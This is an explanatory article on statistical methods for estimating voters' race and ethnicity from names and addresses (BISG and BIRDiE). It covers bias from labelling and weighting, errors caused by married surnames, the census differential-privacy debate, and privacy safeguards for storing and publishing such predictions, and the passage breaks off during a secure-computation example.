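Even a method that passes its tests gives only probabilities, such as a 55% chance that a voter is White and a 35% chance that the voter is Black. Most studies need a figure for a whole group, such as the number of Black voters in a county or their turnout. Researchers can calculate group figures from the same probabilities in several ways, and the results can differ by more than 20 percentage points.

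### Giving each voter one label

Suppose 1,000 voters each have a 55% chance of being White, a 35% chance of being Black and a 10% chance of belonging to another group. About 350 of them should be Black. Thresholding, which replaces a voter's probabilities with the most likely group, labels all 1,000 White. White is the best guess for each voter, but every mistake counts someone from another group as White, so the mistakes don't cancel out, however large the file is.

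In *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a national file from the vendor TargetSmart. The file covers 261.5 million people and gives each one a set of probabilities and a single label, which is nearly always the most likely group. The researchers compared the labels with self-reported race for 6.4 million North Carolina voters. Counting voters by label gave 10.1% more White voters and 28.2% fewer Black voters than self-reported race did, a shortfall of more than 400,000 Black voters.

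The vendor's probabilities were too low for Black voters, which accounts for 16.3 points of that 28.2-point shortfall, and turning those probabilities into labels accounts for the other 11.9. The probabilities alone would have overcounted Asian voters by 10.8%, but the labels undercounted them by 20.1%. Labelling undercounts small groups the most because few people have a name and address that make a small group the most likely answer.

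Dong and colleagues then compared the labels in every state with the sum of the vendor's probabilities. Counting the labels gave fewer voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states, and the shortfall tended to be larger in whiter states. A researcher who counts the labels will therefore make most states look whiter than even the vendor's model implies.

Some researchers label only the people whose top probability reaches 80% and drop the rest. Dong and colleagues tested this and several other rules in North Carolina. The last column of the table adds up the errors in each group's share of voters, so a lower number is better.

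| How the rule assigns labels | Voters labelled correctly | Total error in group shares |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely group | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Most likely group, if at least 80% likely | 92.8% of the 68% it labels | 35.2 points |
| Random draw using each voter's probabilities | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
| Matching to expected totals | 84.1% | 7.4 points |
| Matching within each county | 83.4% | 7.4 points |

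The 80% rule looks best if one checks only the labelled voters, and it gives by far the worst picture of the electorate.

Dong and colleagues propose matching as a fix. The software adds up the probabilities for each group to get its expected number of members, then assigns exactly that many labels, keeping them as likely as possible. In the example of 1,000 voters, it would label 350 of them Black. Matching needs no data beyond the probabilities, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points in North Carolina.

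Matching repeats any error in the probabilities, so it would still undercount North Carolina's Black voters by 16.3%. When Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with public models, two of them gave White voters probabilities that were much too low, and matching made the totals worse than ordinary thresholding did. Matching only the state total can also draw most of the minority labels from the counties where those groups are concentrated, so the researchers offer a county version. A matched label is also very weak evidence of an individual's race. The model can't distinguish among the 1,000 voters in the example, so the choice of which 350 to label Black is arbitrary.

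Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, found the same undercount among the 1.6 million people at American institutions who were first authors on scientific articles between 2008 and 2019. They predicted race from names alone and kept only people with at least a 90% probability of belonging to one group. Every version of this rule severely under-represented Black authors. The surname Washington meets a 90% threshold because 92% of its holders are Black, but common surnames such as Williams do not. At some cut-offs, the rule over-represented Asian and Hispanic authors.

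Kozlowski and colleagues measured the undercount against the sum of surname probabilities because nobody had asked the authors they studied their race, so the size of the undercount is itself an estimate. The advice they draw from it is still sound. They recommend counting each person fractionally, for example as 0.35 of a Black author and 0.55 of a White one, and using the results only to study groups.

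### How labels distort a gap

Labels usually bias comparisons between groups as well as counts.

Chasalow and colleagues calculated the size of this effect inside a single area, assuming that names don't affect the outcome once race is known. The measured gap between Black and White voters is the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of two error rates. One is the share of people labelled Black who are White, and the other is the share of people labelled White who are Black. With rates of 30% and 15%, the measured gap is 55% of the true gap, which is why the 50-point gap in the earlier example of a Democratic primary shrank to 27.5 points. The formula holds even if every probability is exactly right, so a better prediction model helps only to the extent that it makes the labels more certain.

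Labelling each person with a single predicted race can exaggerate a gap between groups when the data cover several areas. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. If the researcher predicts race from neighbourhood alone, everyone in the rich neighbourhood is labelled advantaged and everyone in the poor one disadvantaged, so the gap appears to be 100 points.

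Turnout can behave like either example. If Black voters vote less than their White neighbours, labels make the estimated gap too small. If turnout depends mainly on the neighbourhood, labels make it too large. Both are usually true to some degree, so a researcher can't correct the estimate by assuming that it is too small. Chen and colleagues tested labels on real mortgage applications and found that they mostly exaggerated the gap between groups, by an amount that varied strongly with the cut-off.

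### Why weighting is biased too

Researchers can instead keep the probabilities and use them as weights. A voter with a 35% chance of being Black and a 55% chance of being White counts as 0.35 of a person in the Black average and 0.55 in the White average. Imai and Khanna estimated turnout in Florida this way.

Weighting clearly improves estimates of group size. Chasalow and colleagues ran BISG on Florida's voters and estimated the electorate's racial make-up both by labelling voters and by averaging their probabilities. Labels overstated the White share by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

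Weighting also gives the right answer in the lending example, where approval depended only on the neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues proved that, in general, weighting is unbiased in a large sample if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same inputs to the prediction method. For BISG, these are people who share a surname and live in the same area.

That condition is hard to believe for turnout or party. It requires a Black voter named Williams and a White voter named Williams on the same block to be equally likely to register as Democrats. If they are not, weighting blends their behaviour because it gives both the same race probabilities.

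Consider one neighbourhood where 80% of White voters and 60% of Black voters turn out, whatever their surname. There are only two surnames.

| | Surname A | Surname B |
|---|---|---|
| White voters | 70 | 30 |
| Black voters | 30 | 70 |
| Turnout of everyone with the surname | 74% | 66% |

The true gap is 20 points. Labeling everyone with surname A as White and everyone with surname B as Black would give a gap of 8 points. Weighting voters by their predicted probabilities gives a White turnout of 0.7 × 74 + 0.3 × 66, or 71.6%, and a Black turnout of 68.4%, a gap of only 3.2 points. Collecting data on more voters would not correct either estimate.

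With two groups, the size of the error in a group's weighted estimate is the average of p(1 − p) times the gap over all voters, divided by the group's share of voters. Here p is the probability that a voter belongs to the group, given their surname and area, and the gap is the difference in turnout between the group and everyone else with that surname in that area. In the example the error is 0.21 × 20 ÷ 0.5, or 8.4 points, which makes White turnout 8.4 points too low and Black turnout 8.4 points too high. Since p(1 − p) is largest when p is near 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%, weighting causes the most error where names are least informative about race. In the United States, this mainly affects comparisons between Black and White people.

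Weighting by predicted probabilities of race usually makes a gap look too small. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a study of small business loans in which weighting by BISG put the racial gap in approvals at 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the probabilities came from photographs. Both figures are estimates, because the photographs also gave only predictions of race. Weighting can also overstate a gap if the group that is behind overall is ahead of its immediate neighbours.

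### Using surnames to recover the gap

The table of two surnames contains enough information to find the true answer. If White turnout is W and Black turnout is B, then:

0.7W + 0.3B = 74

0.3W + 0.7B = 66

The only solution is W = 80 and B = 60. The calculation uses only the racial make-up of each surname, the turnout of people with that surname, and the assumption that people of the same race vote at the same rate whatever their surname. It does not require deciding which individuals are Black.

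*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) builds this idea into a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). It mainly assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area who share the same other recorded characteristics. For example, White voters named Smith should be as likely to register as Democrats as White voters named Thomas who live nearby. BIRDiE allows race itself to have any effect on the outcome, whereas weighting assumes it has none.

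Real files contain many thousands of surnames, so no solution fits all the equations exactly, and solving them directly can give impossible answers such as a turnout of 104%. BIRDiE instead makes its estimate in four steps.

1. The researcher runs BISG, or another method that produces probabilities, without using the outcome.
2. The researcher chooses how the outcome may vary by place. The model can use one rate per group for the whole state, a separate rate for every area, or a compromise in which areas with few members of a group borrow information from the others. McCartan and colleagues recommend the compromise.
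3. Starting from a rough estimate of each group's rates, the software updates each voter's probabilities using what that voter did.
4. It recalculates the group rates from the updated probabilities and repeats the third step until the rates stop changing.

Suppose a voter has a 35% chance of being Black and a 65% chance of being White, and the current estimate is that 80% of Black voters and 30% of White voters in the area are registered Democrats. If this voter is a registered Democrat, the chance of being Black rises to 59%, which is 0.35 × 0.8 divided by the sum of 0.35 × 0.8 and 0.65 × 0.3. If not, it falls to 13%. Weighting misses this information because it uses probabilities calculated without the outcome, which here is party registration.

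McCartan and colleagues tested the method on a random sample of one million voters from North Carolina's October 2022 voter file, using party registration as the outcome. They estimated how many percentage points more likely Black voters were than White voters to be registered Democrats.

| Method | Estimated gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 | |
| Weighting | 24.1 | −30.5 |
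| Thresholding | 32.5 | −22.1 |
| BIRDiE, separate rate for each area | 47.9 | −6.7 |
| BIRDiE, compromise model | 48.5 | −6.1 |

All four estimates started from the same BISG probabilities. Thresholding came closer than weighting here, though both results are too poor to use.

In the same test, BIRDiE's group estimates were about equally good with census blocks and with counties, although BISG labelled 79.6% of voters correctly with blocks and 76.2% with counties. A researcher who only wants group figures can therefore use less detailed location data than one who wants accurate labels.

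The evidence for BIRDiE is strong, but it comes from one state and an outcome on which Black and White voters differ greatly. The test excluded about 22% of the state's records because they lacked race or couldn't be linked to a vendor's file. Even the best version of BIRDiE underestimated the gap between Black and White voters by 6 points. All the methods had fairly small errors for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters, so BIRDiE's advantage was mostly in estimates for Black and White voters.

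No estimator can correct for probabilities that are wrong on average. McCartan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to care more about calibration than about how many individuals a method classifies correctly. If a method is calibrated, about 35% of the people it gives a 35% chance of being Black are Black, and researchers can test this directly on a labelled local sample. They should also start from the racial make-up of the people in their file instead of the country's. Kozlowski and colleagues found that 24.5% of the scientific authors with listed surnames were Asian, compared with 5.0% of the census population, so using national shares for unlisted names would have missed many Asian authors.

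First names make individual labels more accurate, but parents' choice of first name often reflects income and education, which also affect turnout. First names can therefore violate BIRDiE's assumption more easily than surnames. It is worth running BIRDiE with and without first names and treating a large difference as a warning.

### Where surnames are related to the outcome

BIRDiE's assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. If a campaign sends reminders to people with Hispanic surnames, it will raise turnout more among Hispanic voters named Garcia than among those named Smith. Among Asian Americans, surnames reflect national origin, and Indian, Chinese and Vietnamese Americans don't all vote alike.

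McCartan and colleagues checked for this by sorting surnames into nine groups, such as names common among descendants of recent European immigrants, and letting party registration differ between the groups. The estimated registration rates changed by 1 point on average and 3.6 points at most. That is reassuring for estimates covering all Black voters or all White voters. But the check didn't separate women from men, and the assumption fails mainly among women.

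Most American women who marry men take their husband's surname. If the husband is of another race, the woman's surname then predicts his race instead of hers. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured the effect using records of more than 38 million voters in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina. BISG with first names added correctly labelled 55.2% of Asian women, compared with 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women, compared with 85.8% of Hispanic men. The difference among White voters was about one percentage point, and among Black voters the method was slightly more accurate for women.

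The voter files don't record marriages, so Dasanaike treated a man and a woman of similar age in the same household as a couple. Some of those pairs must be siblings or housemates. The clearest evidence that marriage causes the errors therefore comes from North Carolina, where old voter files show the surname a woman used before she changed it. The test compared each woman's old and current surnames, and included only women who now live with a man who shares their current surname.

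| Women whose surname changed, 2005–2026 | Correct with current surname | Correct with earlier surname |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, partner of another race | 10.9% | 50.6% |
| Asian, partner of another race | 13.5% | 40.1% |
| Hispanic, Hispanic partner | 72.5% | 66.6% |
| Asian, Asian partner | 72.0% | 67.6% |

Using women's earlier surnames improved predictions only for those with partners of another race, as one would expect if taking a husband's surname causes the errors. Excluding all women who share a surname with a partner of another race cut the accuracy gap between Asian men and women from 9.6 points to 4.9, so about half of the gap has some other cause.

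These errors matter because the misclassified women don't vote like other women of their race. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a White partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. The women with White partners were also more likely to vote in 2024 (85.1% vs. 75.1%). Surname is therefore related to both party and turnout among Asian women, and BIRDiE treats that relationship as if it came from race. In the three states that register voters by party, BIRDiE estimated that Asian women were 9.4 points more Democratic than Asian men, compared with 5.2 points by self-reported race.

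### The size of the married-surname error

Dasanaike derived a formula for the error in a weighted estimate for the women of one group:

bias = δ × m(1 − m)(aₒ − aₘ) ÷ [m·aₘ + (1 − m)·aₒ]

Here m is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The method gives each woman a probability of belonging to her own group, and aₘ is the average of these probabilities for the women counted in m, while aₒ is the average for the group's other women. The last term, δ, is the difference in the outcome between the other women and the women counted in m.

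Suppose 13% of the women in a group have the surname of a husband of another race. The method gives these women an average probability of 0.10 of belonging to the group, compared with 0.60 for the others, and 40% of them are Democrats, compared with 50% of the others. The true Democratic share is 48.7%, but the estimate is 49.8% because these women get only 2.4% of the weight. The formula gives the difference directly, as 10 × 0.0566 ÷ 0.535, or about 1.1 points.

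An error of 1.1 points is small beside the 30-point error that weighting produced on party registration. It matters most when comparing women with men, since that gap may be only a few points wide. The formula also leaves out women of other races whom the method wrongly adds to the group, and it understates BIRDiE's error. Under the formula, married surnames would widen the partisan gender gap among Asian voters by 1.4 points, but BIRDiE's actual error was 4.2 points. Researchers should treat the formula's result as a minimum.

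The formula is useful because m can come from census data on intermarriage, so it works in states that don't record race. The predicted error in Asian women's Democratic share was 0.7 points in New York and 0.9 in California, but between 3.0 and 4.1 in Montana, Wyoming, Maine and West Virginia, where many Asian women have husbands of another race. A survey would also reach very few Asian voters in those four states, so researchers are least likely to notice the error there.

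Dasanaike tried several corrections. Many women in the South keep their maiden name as a middle name, and the software can use it instead of the married surname. When it can't find a maiden name, it can drop the surname and predict from the first name and address alone. The table shows the gender gap in Democratic registration among Asian voters under each version.

| Surname used for women | BIRDiE's estimate | Error |
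|---|---|---|
| Current surname | 9.4 | +4.2 |
| Maiden name where found, for women in couples | 8.0 | +2.8 |
| Maiden name where found, for all women | 7.3 | +2.1 |
| Maiden name where found, otherwise no shared surname | 6.4 | +1.2 |

Every correction has drawbacks. In North Carolina the middle-name rule found only 20% of the earlier surnames, and South Carolina's file has no usable middle names. Dropping the surname removes useful information about most women, whose husbands are of their own race. It also raised the error in the estimated gender gap in turnout among Black voters from 0.3 points to 1.0. Giving the married surname less weight instead of dropping it did not improve BIRDiE's estimates.

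The error can change a published finding. Dasanaike repeated a 2022 study of turnout in congressional districts, using elections from 2012 to 2018. With current surnames, Asian women's turnout was 1.1 percentage points higher than Asian men's. With married surnames removed, the gap was 4.2 points. In the states that record race, the corrected method gave a gap of 3.8 points and self-reported race gave 3.7, so the 4.2-point estimate is much more believable. The 2022 study's conclusion that the gender gap was smallest among White voters still holds and looks stronger.

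These errors are a reason to check estimates for women separately. For comparisons of Black and White voters as a whole, BIRDiE is still far better than weighting or labels.

In Lebanon, a married woman keeps her own surname, but the state moves her registration to her husband's home locality. The method that combines names with localities correctly identified the religious sect of 88.6% of women registered under their own sect, but 29.4% of women registered under another. Using names alone raised the second figure to 52.0%. Removing the surname, the best correction for American estimates of Asian women, would be the wrong one in Lebanon because the registered locality is the misleading information. Anyone using these methods abroad needs to find out how marriage changes voter records before choosing a correction.

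### Matching the estimator to the question

The choice depends mostly on how race could be connected to the outcome.

| Research question | Suitable estimator | Does anyone need an individual label? |
|---|---|---|
| How many of an area's voters belong to a group? | Sum of the probabilities, adjusted to known totals | No |
| Does an official or a program that sees only names and addresses treat groups differently? | Weighting, with everything the decision-maker saw included in the prediction | No |
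| Do groups differ in turnout, party or donations? | BIRDiE, checked against a small survey | No |
| Do women and men in a group differ? | BIRDiE, with and without married surnames | No |
| How did each group vote in a secret ballot? | Sums of probabilities by precinct, then ecological inference | No |
| Which households should get a leaflet in Spanish? | A cut-off chosen for precision | Yes |

Weighting is the better choice for comparing outcomes only in the case in the second row. In the earlier example of election officials answering emails, the sender's race can influence the reply only through the name. BIRDiE would be wrong there because it assumes that the name has no effect of its own.

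The third row applies to most studies of voters. The main practical obstacle is that BIRDiE works with categories, which suits turnout and party, but a researcher has to sort donations into bands first. As a by-product, BIRDiE makes individual predictions more accurate. In North Carolina, the updated probabilities identified the right group for 82.9% of voters, up from 79.6%, because they include each voter's party. McCartan and colleagues urge caution about releasing these individual probabilities.

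Researchers who receive a file with only labels should ask the vendor for the probabilities, which TargetSmart, for one, includes. If the vendor refuses, they can survey voters from each labelled group to estimate the two error rates in the formula from Chasalow and colleagues. For example, if the measured gap is 27.5 points and the error rates are 30% and 15%, the estimated true gap is 27.5 ÷ 0.55, or 50 points. This correction is safe only within one area, and only if names don't affect the outcome, so it is a poor substitute for the probabilities.

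Answering questions about groups never requires labeling a named person. BISG and BIRDiE use each voter's probabilities in their calculations, but they produce a short table of rates for publication. Labels are necessary only when someone intends to treat individuals differently, by writing to them, calling them or leaving them out. Even a researcher who wants enough Black respondents in a survey can avoid labels. Where the law allows it, the researcher can select voters at random, giving those who are more likely to be Black a higher chance of selection, then ask all respondents their race and weight the answers to correct for the uneven selection.

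## Protecting privacy when storing and sharing predictions

Software that estimates a group's turnout calculates each voter's probability of belonging to a race or ethnicity, even though the estimate doesn't require a label for any named person. Someone can steal, leak or subpoena those probabilities while they are stored. How carefully researchers should guard them depends partly on whether they are private at all, since BISG uses only names, addresses and census tables that anyone can get. Political scientists and privacy researchers argued about this question in 2021.

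### The dispute over census noise

Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. In the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau protected the data in its detailed tables by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. Its own tests later showed that this protection was too weak. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that the Bureau found it could reidentify more than 52 million people, about 17% of the population, by linking 2010 census records to commercial data.

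For 2020 the Bureau switched to differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to published counts. This limits how much any one person's record can affect what the agency publishes. For any possible result:

Pr(result with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without it)

The agency chooses ε, and a smaller ε means more noise. At ε = 0.1, including someone's record makes any result at most 11% more likely, so readers learn almost nothing from its inclusion. At ε = 4.5, including the record can make a result up to 90 times as likely, and at ε = 12.2, up to about 200,000 times.

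In April 2021 the Bureau released test versions of the 2010 census with noise at those last two levels and gave the public a month to comment. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues used these versions in BISG to predict the race of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021). They later tested the weaker noise (ε = 19.61) that the Bureau chose for the 2020 census. The table shows the share of voters whose most likely group differed from their self-reported race.

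| Names used | Names alone | 2010 census | ε = 4.5 | ε = 12.2 | ε = 19.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 40.9% | 15.1% | 15.6% | 15.1% | 15.5% |
| First name and surname | 27.5% | 12.1% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| First, middle and surname | 19.0% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 9.9% | 10.2% |

The noise made almost no difference. An early version of the paper concluded that the new system "may not provide universal privacy protection".

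Within days, ten privacy researchers, three of whom had helped invent differential privacy, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They compared BISG to the discovery that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows that a man smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer, but the medical studies behind that conclusion didn't violate his privacy, because he wasn't in them. In the same way, BISG applies a general pattern linking names, places and ethnicity, so the prediction changes if the person moves. They therefore saw the North Carolina results as good news, since researchers could still learn the pattern from the noisy data.

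A simple test is whether the prediction would change if the person had never answered the census. Suppose a voter named Garcia lives on a block where 80 of the 100 residents are Hispanic. Without her record, the count would be 79 out of 99, and the prediction would barely change.

The argument is weaker for tiny blocks. Suppose only one of a block's four residents, a woman, is Asian. If 90% of people with her surname are Asian and 5% are White, exact counts give her about a 98% probability of being Asian. If the census had missed her, the block's Asian share and her probability would both be zero. The prediction depends almost entirely on her own census answer, and noise is supposed to hide that dependence.

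### What each side got right

Kenny and colleagues revised the paper after reading the reply. In a later response, *Comment*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) conceded that some of their early wording had been too strong and that accurate BISG predictions don't violate differential privacy. But they argued that the public may care instead about how confidently a stranger can work out a person's race from all the information the stranger has. They cited a report commissioned by the Bureau that described this as the risk that mattered. Census tables do expose people by that standard, because adding them to names changed the estimated probability of a voter's own race by a factor of about 2 for the average White voter and 14 for the average Asian voter.

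Those factors are probably too high. About 70% of the voters were White, so labelling everyone White would have produced an error of about 30%, well below the 40.9% in the table for surnames alone. The names-only predictions apparently didn't use even the state's overall racial make-up, which anyone can find without detailed census tables.

Kenny and colleagues' argument about the strength of the guarantee was better supported. At ε = 19.61, the mathematical limit is a factor of more than 328 million, which is a very weak guarantee. In practice, the noise probably protects people much better than this worst-case limit, but we can't tell from the formula how much better.

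A contributor to a statistics blog who signs as Jessica supports differential privacy but doubted that the public could accept two positions taken in the dispute. The Bureau had treated it as alarming that an attacker could recover the race and other details of 17% of people, or 58% with better names and addresses, but its defenders said that predicting race correctly for about 90% of voters was no threat.

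The 90% figure overstates the power of prediction, because most of those voters were White and easy to guess. A reconstructed census record would also identify the Black voters in mostly White suburbs whom BISG misses. Differential privacy gives the most protection to people whose answers others can't guess from their neighbours, and a leak would harm these people most.

Differential privacy doesn't protect people whose race is easy to guess from their name and address, and it isn't meant to. A landlord who turns away applicants with a high predicted probability of being Black harms them just as much as one who turns them away after seeing their census forms. Bun and colleagues are right that the Census Bureau hasn't betrayed those applicants, but whoever attached a race to their names and addresses is still responsible for that choice. A researcher who does this should protect the predictions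 as carefully as if the voters had disclosed their race in confidence.

Noise can also cause errors in small areas. Kenny and colleagues simulated 10,000 ways of dividing East Ramapo, the New York school district from the voting rights case, into voting districts. They predicted voters' race with the original 2010 census and with the noisy ε = 12.2 version. Of the 6,774 plans with two majority-minority districts according to the original data, 56% had only one according to the noisy data. The noisy data never produced an overcount. This was a single small place, but courts use BISG in places like it.

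### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned it from using noise or swapping in new statistics. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that it will now publish less detailed figures and, as a last resort, withhold some. The ban doesn't affect the 2020 census tables, so BISG still works as before.

The department says that noise undermined confidence in its statistics. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026), responds that banning noise doesn't remove the trade-off between privacy and detail. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that the 2030 redistricting data would lose so much detail that most political mapmakers couldn't use them, according to Aspen Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less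 data* (2026). The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director, supports the ban but has a different objection to noise. It complained that differential privacy makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", meaning their citizenship.

Less geographic detail would hurt individual predictions more than group estimates. BIRDiE's group estimates in North Carolina were about as accurate with counties as with blocks.

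Losing the race question altogether would be far worse. In September the Census Bureau (2026) proposed rules restricting demographic questions on the census form, with comments due by 13 October. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), the 2030 census would stop asking about race and ethnicity, which every census has covered since 1790. Legal challenges are likely, and a new president could reverse the plan in 2029. If the plan survives, BISG will have to rely on increasingly outdated 2020 tables or on surveys. The one-year figures from the largest of these surveys, the American Community Survey, are delayed indefinitely, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026). Researchers might then build neighbourhood figures from voter files that record race, which need much more protection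 than census tables because they list individual people.

### Separating labels from names

The software needs each voter's name and address to calculate the probabilities, but the later analysis usually doesn't. The researcher can give every voter a random number and split the data into two files, one with the number, name and address, and the other with the number, county, turnout and probabilities. Someone outside the project should hold the first file. Anyone who steals only the second file won't get the voters' names or addresses.

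This protection is easy to undo by accident, because the public voter file contains much of the same information. Ten past elections can produce 1,024 different patterns of voting and not voting. In a precinct of 1,500, many people will have a unique combination of voting pattern and year of birth, so a thief could find their names in the public file. The second file should therefore keep only the election under study, broad age bands and the largest geographic area the analysis allows.

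The probabilities can also identify people. A value such as 0.531764 comes from one surname on one block, and anyone can run the same free software on the voter file to see whose value matches. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 makes most of these matches useless and has little effect on totals for thousands of voters. Replacing the state's voter ID with a version scrambled by a standard formula doesn't hide it, because a thief can scramble every ID in the public file and compare, so the replacement ID has to be random.

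Keeping names and predictions in separate files has little effect on accuracy if the researcher calculates the group estimates first. But it makes mistakes harder to trace, because an analyst who sees a strange probability can't check the name that produced it. BIRDiE also requires surnames and places, so changing the model later means rejoining the files.

### Deleting the probabilities

Deleting the probabilities once the totals are final is the only protection that still works if someone later breaks into the computer or subpoenas the data. The deletion has to cover backups, temporary files and anything a cloud service has stored. The researcher should set the deletion date before starting, because there will always seem to be a reason to keep an old file.

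Deleting predictions does little harm to replication if the researcher records what is needed to reproduce them: the code, the software version, the census tables, any random starting values and the date of the voter file. The date matters most because states keep updating their files, and some don't keep old copies. A researcher who downloads the Ohio file two years later will find that voters have moved, died or registered, and BISG will give the movers new probabilities because it uses their new addresses.

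Some studies cannot delete their data right away. One that follows the same voters over three elections needs to link their records each time, though between elections it can store each voter's random number and delete the probabilities. Expert witnesses may have to keep everything until the case ends.

### Keeping names on the researcher's own computer

BISG runs on an ordinary laptop, so names don't need to leave it, but addresses often do. To find each voter's census block in East Ramapo, Kenny and colleagues used software that sends addresses to the Census Bureau's online service. The Bureau needs only the address, so researchers can leave names out. Commercial mapping services keep records of what customers send, and uploading only the addresses of people predicted to belong to one ethnic group would reveal far more than uploading the whole county's. It is therefore safer to locate everyone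 before predicting anything. Researchers can also download the Bureau's street maps and match addresses offline, though this takes longer and may miss more new addresses.

Language models pose a bigger problem, because using the best ones means sending their makers a list of voters and asking for each voter's ethnic group. Running an open model locally avoids this, but open models did worse in Dasanaike's Florida test, especially for Black voters. Newer open models may well have closed some of that gap, which researchers can easily check on a labelled sample. Running a large open model also requires a university computing cluster.

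If only an outside company's model is accurate enough, the researcher can send each distinct name once, in random order and without addresses or voting history. The company then sees a list of names, but not how many people have each name or where they live. Leaving out the county may lower accuracy, and an unusual full name can still identify someone. A contract that forbids the company to keep the names or train on them helps, although the researcher usually can't check whether the company complies.

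### Publishing totals

A total can also reveal information about individuals if it covers very few people. Researchers usually guard against this by setting a minimum cell size, the smallest number of people a published figure can cover. American health agencies often use 11.

For a plain BISG estimate, a small total reveals little, because a reader could calculate the same thing from public data. It reveals much more when the study used private information, such as survey answers or a party's canvassing notes. A minimum cell size also protects readers from unreliable statistics. With 11 voters in a cell, one person's decision to vote changes turnout by 9 percentage points, so a turnout study should usually set its minimum at several hundred.

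Readers can sometimes work out a hidden small count from the other published figures. Suppose a town's four precincts have an estimated 600, 300, 95 and 5 Black voters, and the researcher publishes the town total of 1,000 but hides the 5. Anyone can recover it by subtracting the other three counts from the total. The researcher therefore has to hide the 95 as well, even though that figure was safe to publish on its own.

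Overlapping totals can reveal the figure for a single person or firm, even when no cell is hidden and every total covers more than one. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork and colleagues, 2026), a protest against the noise ban, gives an example with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. An agency publishes the number of employees for each town, for each type of business, and for the two publicly owned firms, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. Every total covers two firms. Suppose the totals are 30 for North Bend, 50 for South Bend, 55 for the breweries and 35 for the publicly owned firms. The North Bend brewery must then have (35 − 50 + 55) ÷ 2, or 20 employees, and the other three figures follow by subtraction.

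The same can happen to a study that publishes its results by precinct, then by age, then by party. The simplest protection is to publish fewer breakdowns. A researcher can also add noise, since the ban applies only to the government's own statistics. For a count to which each voter adds at most one, noise at ε = 0.1 changes the result by 10 people on average. That makes little difference in a county with 10,000 Black voters, but it is half the group in a precinct with 20. Each further table with the same ε weakens the protection, so a researcher publishing dozens of tables must add more noise to each one to keep the same protection.

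### Sharing name tables and code

Other researchers need the link between names and ethnicity more than they need records of individual people. Rosenman and colleagues published that link without the records, as name dictionaries built from Southern voter files. They pooled seven files per state, partly for privacy, so the dictionaries don't show differences between files. If they had published a separate dictionary for each file, a reader could have subtracted one from the next and learned the race of a newly registered voter with a rare surname.

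Leaving out names that appeared fewer than 25 times also reduced coverage of the surnames on the 2010 census list from 97% to 89%. The loss affects rare names most, and researchers most need a dictionary for those names. The names that remain on both lists still cover more than 91% of the voter records.

The threshold is weaker than it looks because the same person can be counted up to seven times. About 40% of the published surnames appeared between 25 and 49 times, so many may belong to only a few people. This does little harm here because these states already make voters' race public. But anyone who uses the method on a confidential list, such as a register of religion, should count distinct people rather than appearances.

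Researchers can safely share code, but others can't check a result with code alone, and vendors' licences normally keep researchers from sharing the voter file. Kenny and colleagues tested their predictions on the vendor L2's version of the North Carolina file. Someone checking the work can download the state's version, but it differs from L2's cleaned copy, so the numbers won't match exactly. Dong and colleagues' study of TargetSmart labels is harder to check because it examined the vendor's own probabilities, which the state doesn't publish.

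Three partial solutions exist, and each gives up something.

- **Invented voters.** The researcher publishes a made-up file in the same format. Others can run the code and find programming errors, but can't confirm any of the results.
- **An outside check.** A journal or another university with its own licence runs the code on the real file. This confirms the results, but readers have to trust the checker.
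- **A secure facility.** Approved researchers use the real file on computers they can't copy from. The Association of Public Data Users points out that such access requires special permission, confidentiality agreements and staff time, and that many places have no facility nearby. Small universities would struggle most.

An outside check is usually the best choice for a turnout study because it tests the published numbers without requiring anyone to share the labelled file beyond the people already allowed to hold it.

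### Measuring gaps without a labelled list

Secure computation lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. In the simplest version, each person's answer becomes two random-looking numbers, which go to different servers. For example, the answer might be 1 if a voter is Black and 0 if not. Adding the two numbers and keeping only the last two digits gives the answer.

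| | Answer | Number sent to server A | Number sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Sum | 2 | 124 | 178 |

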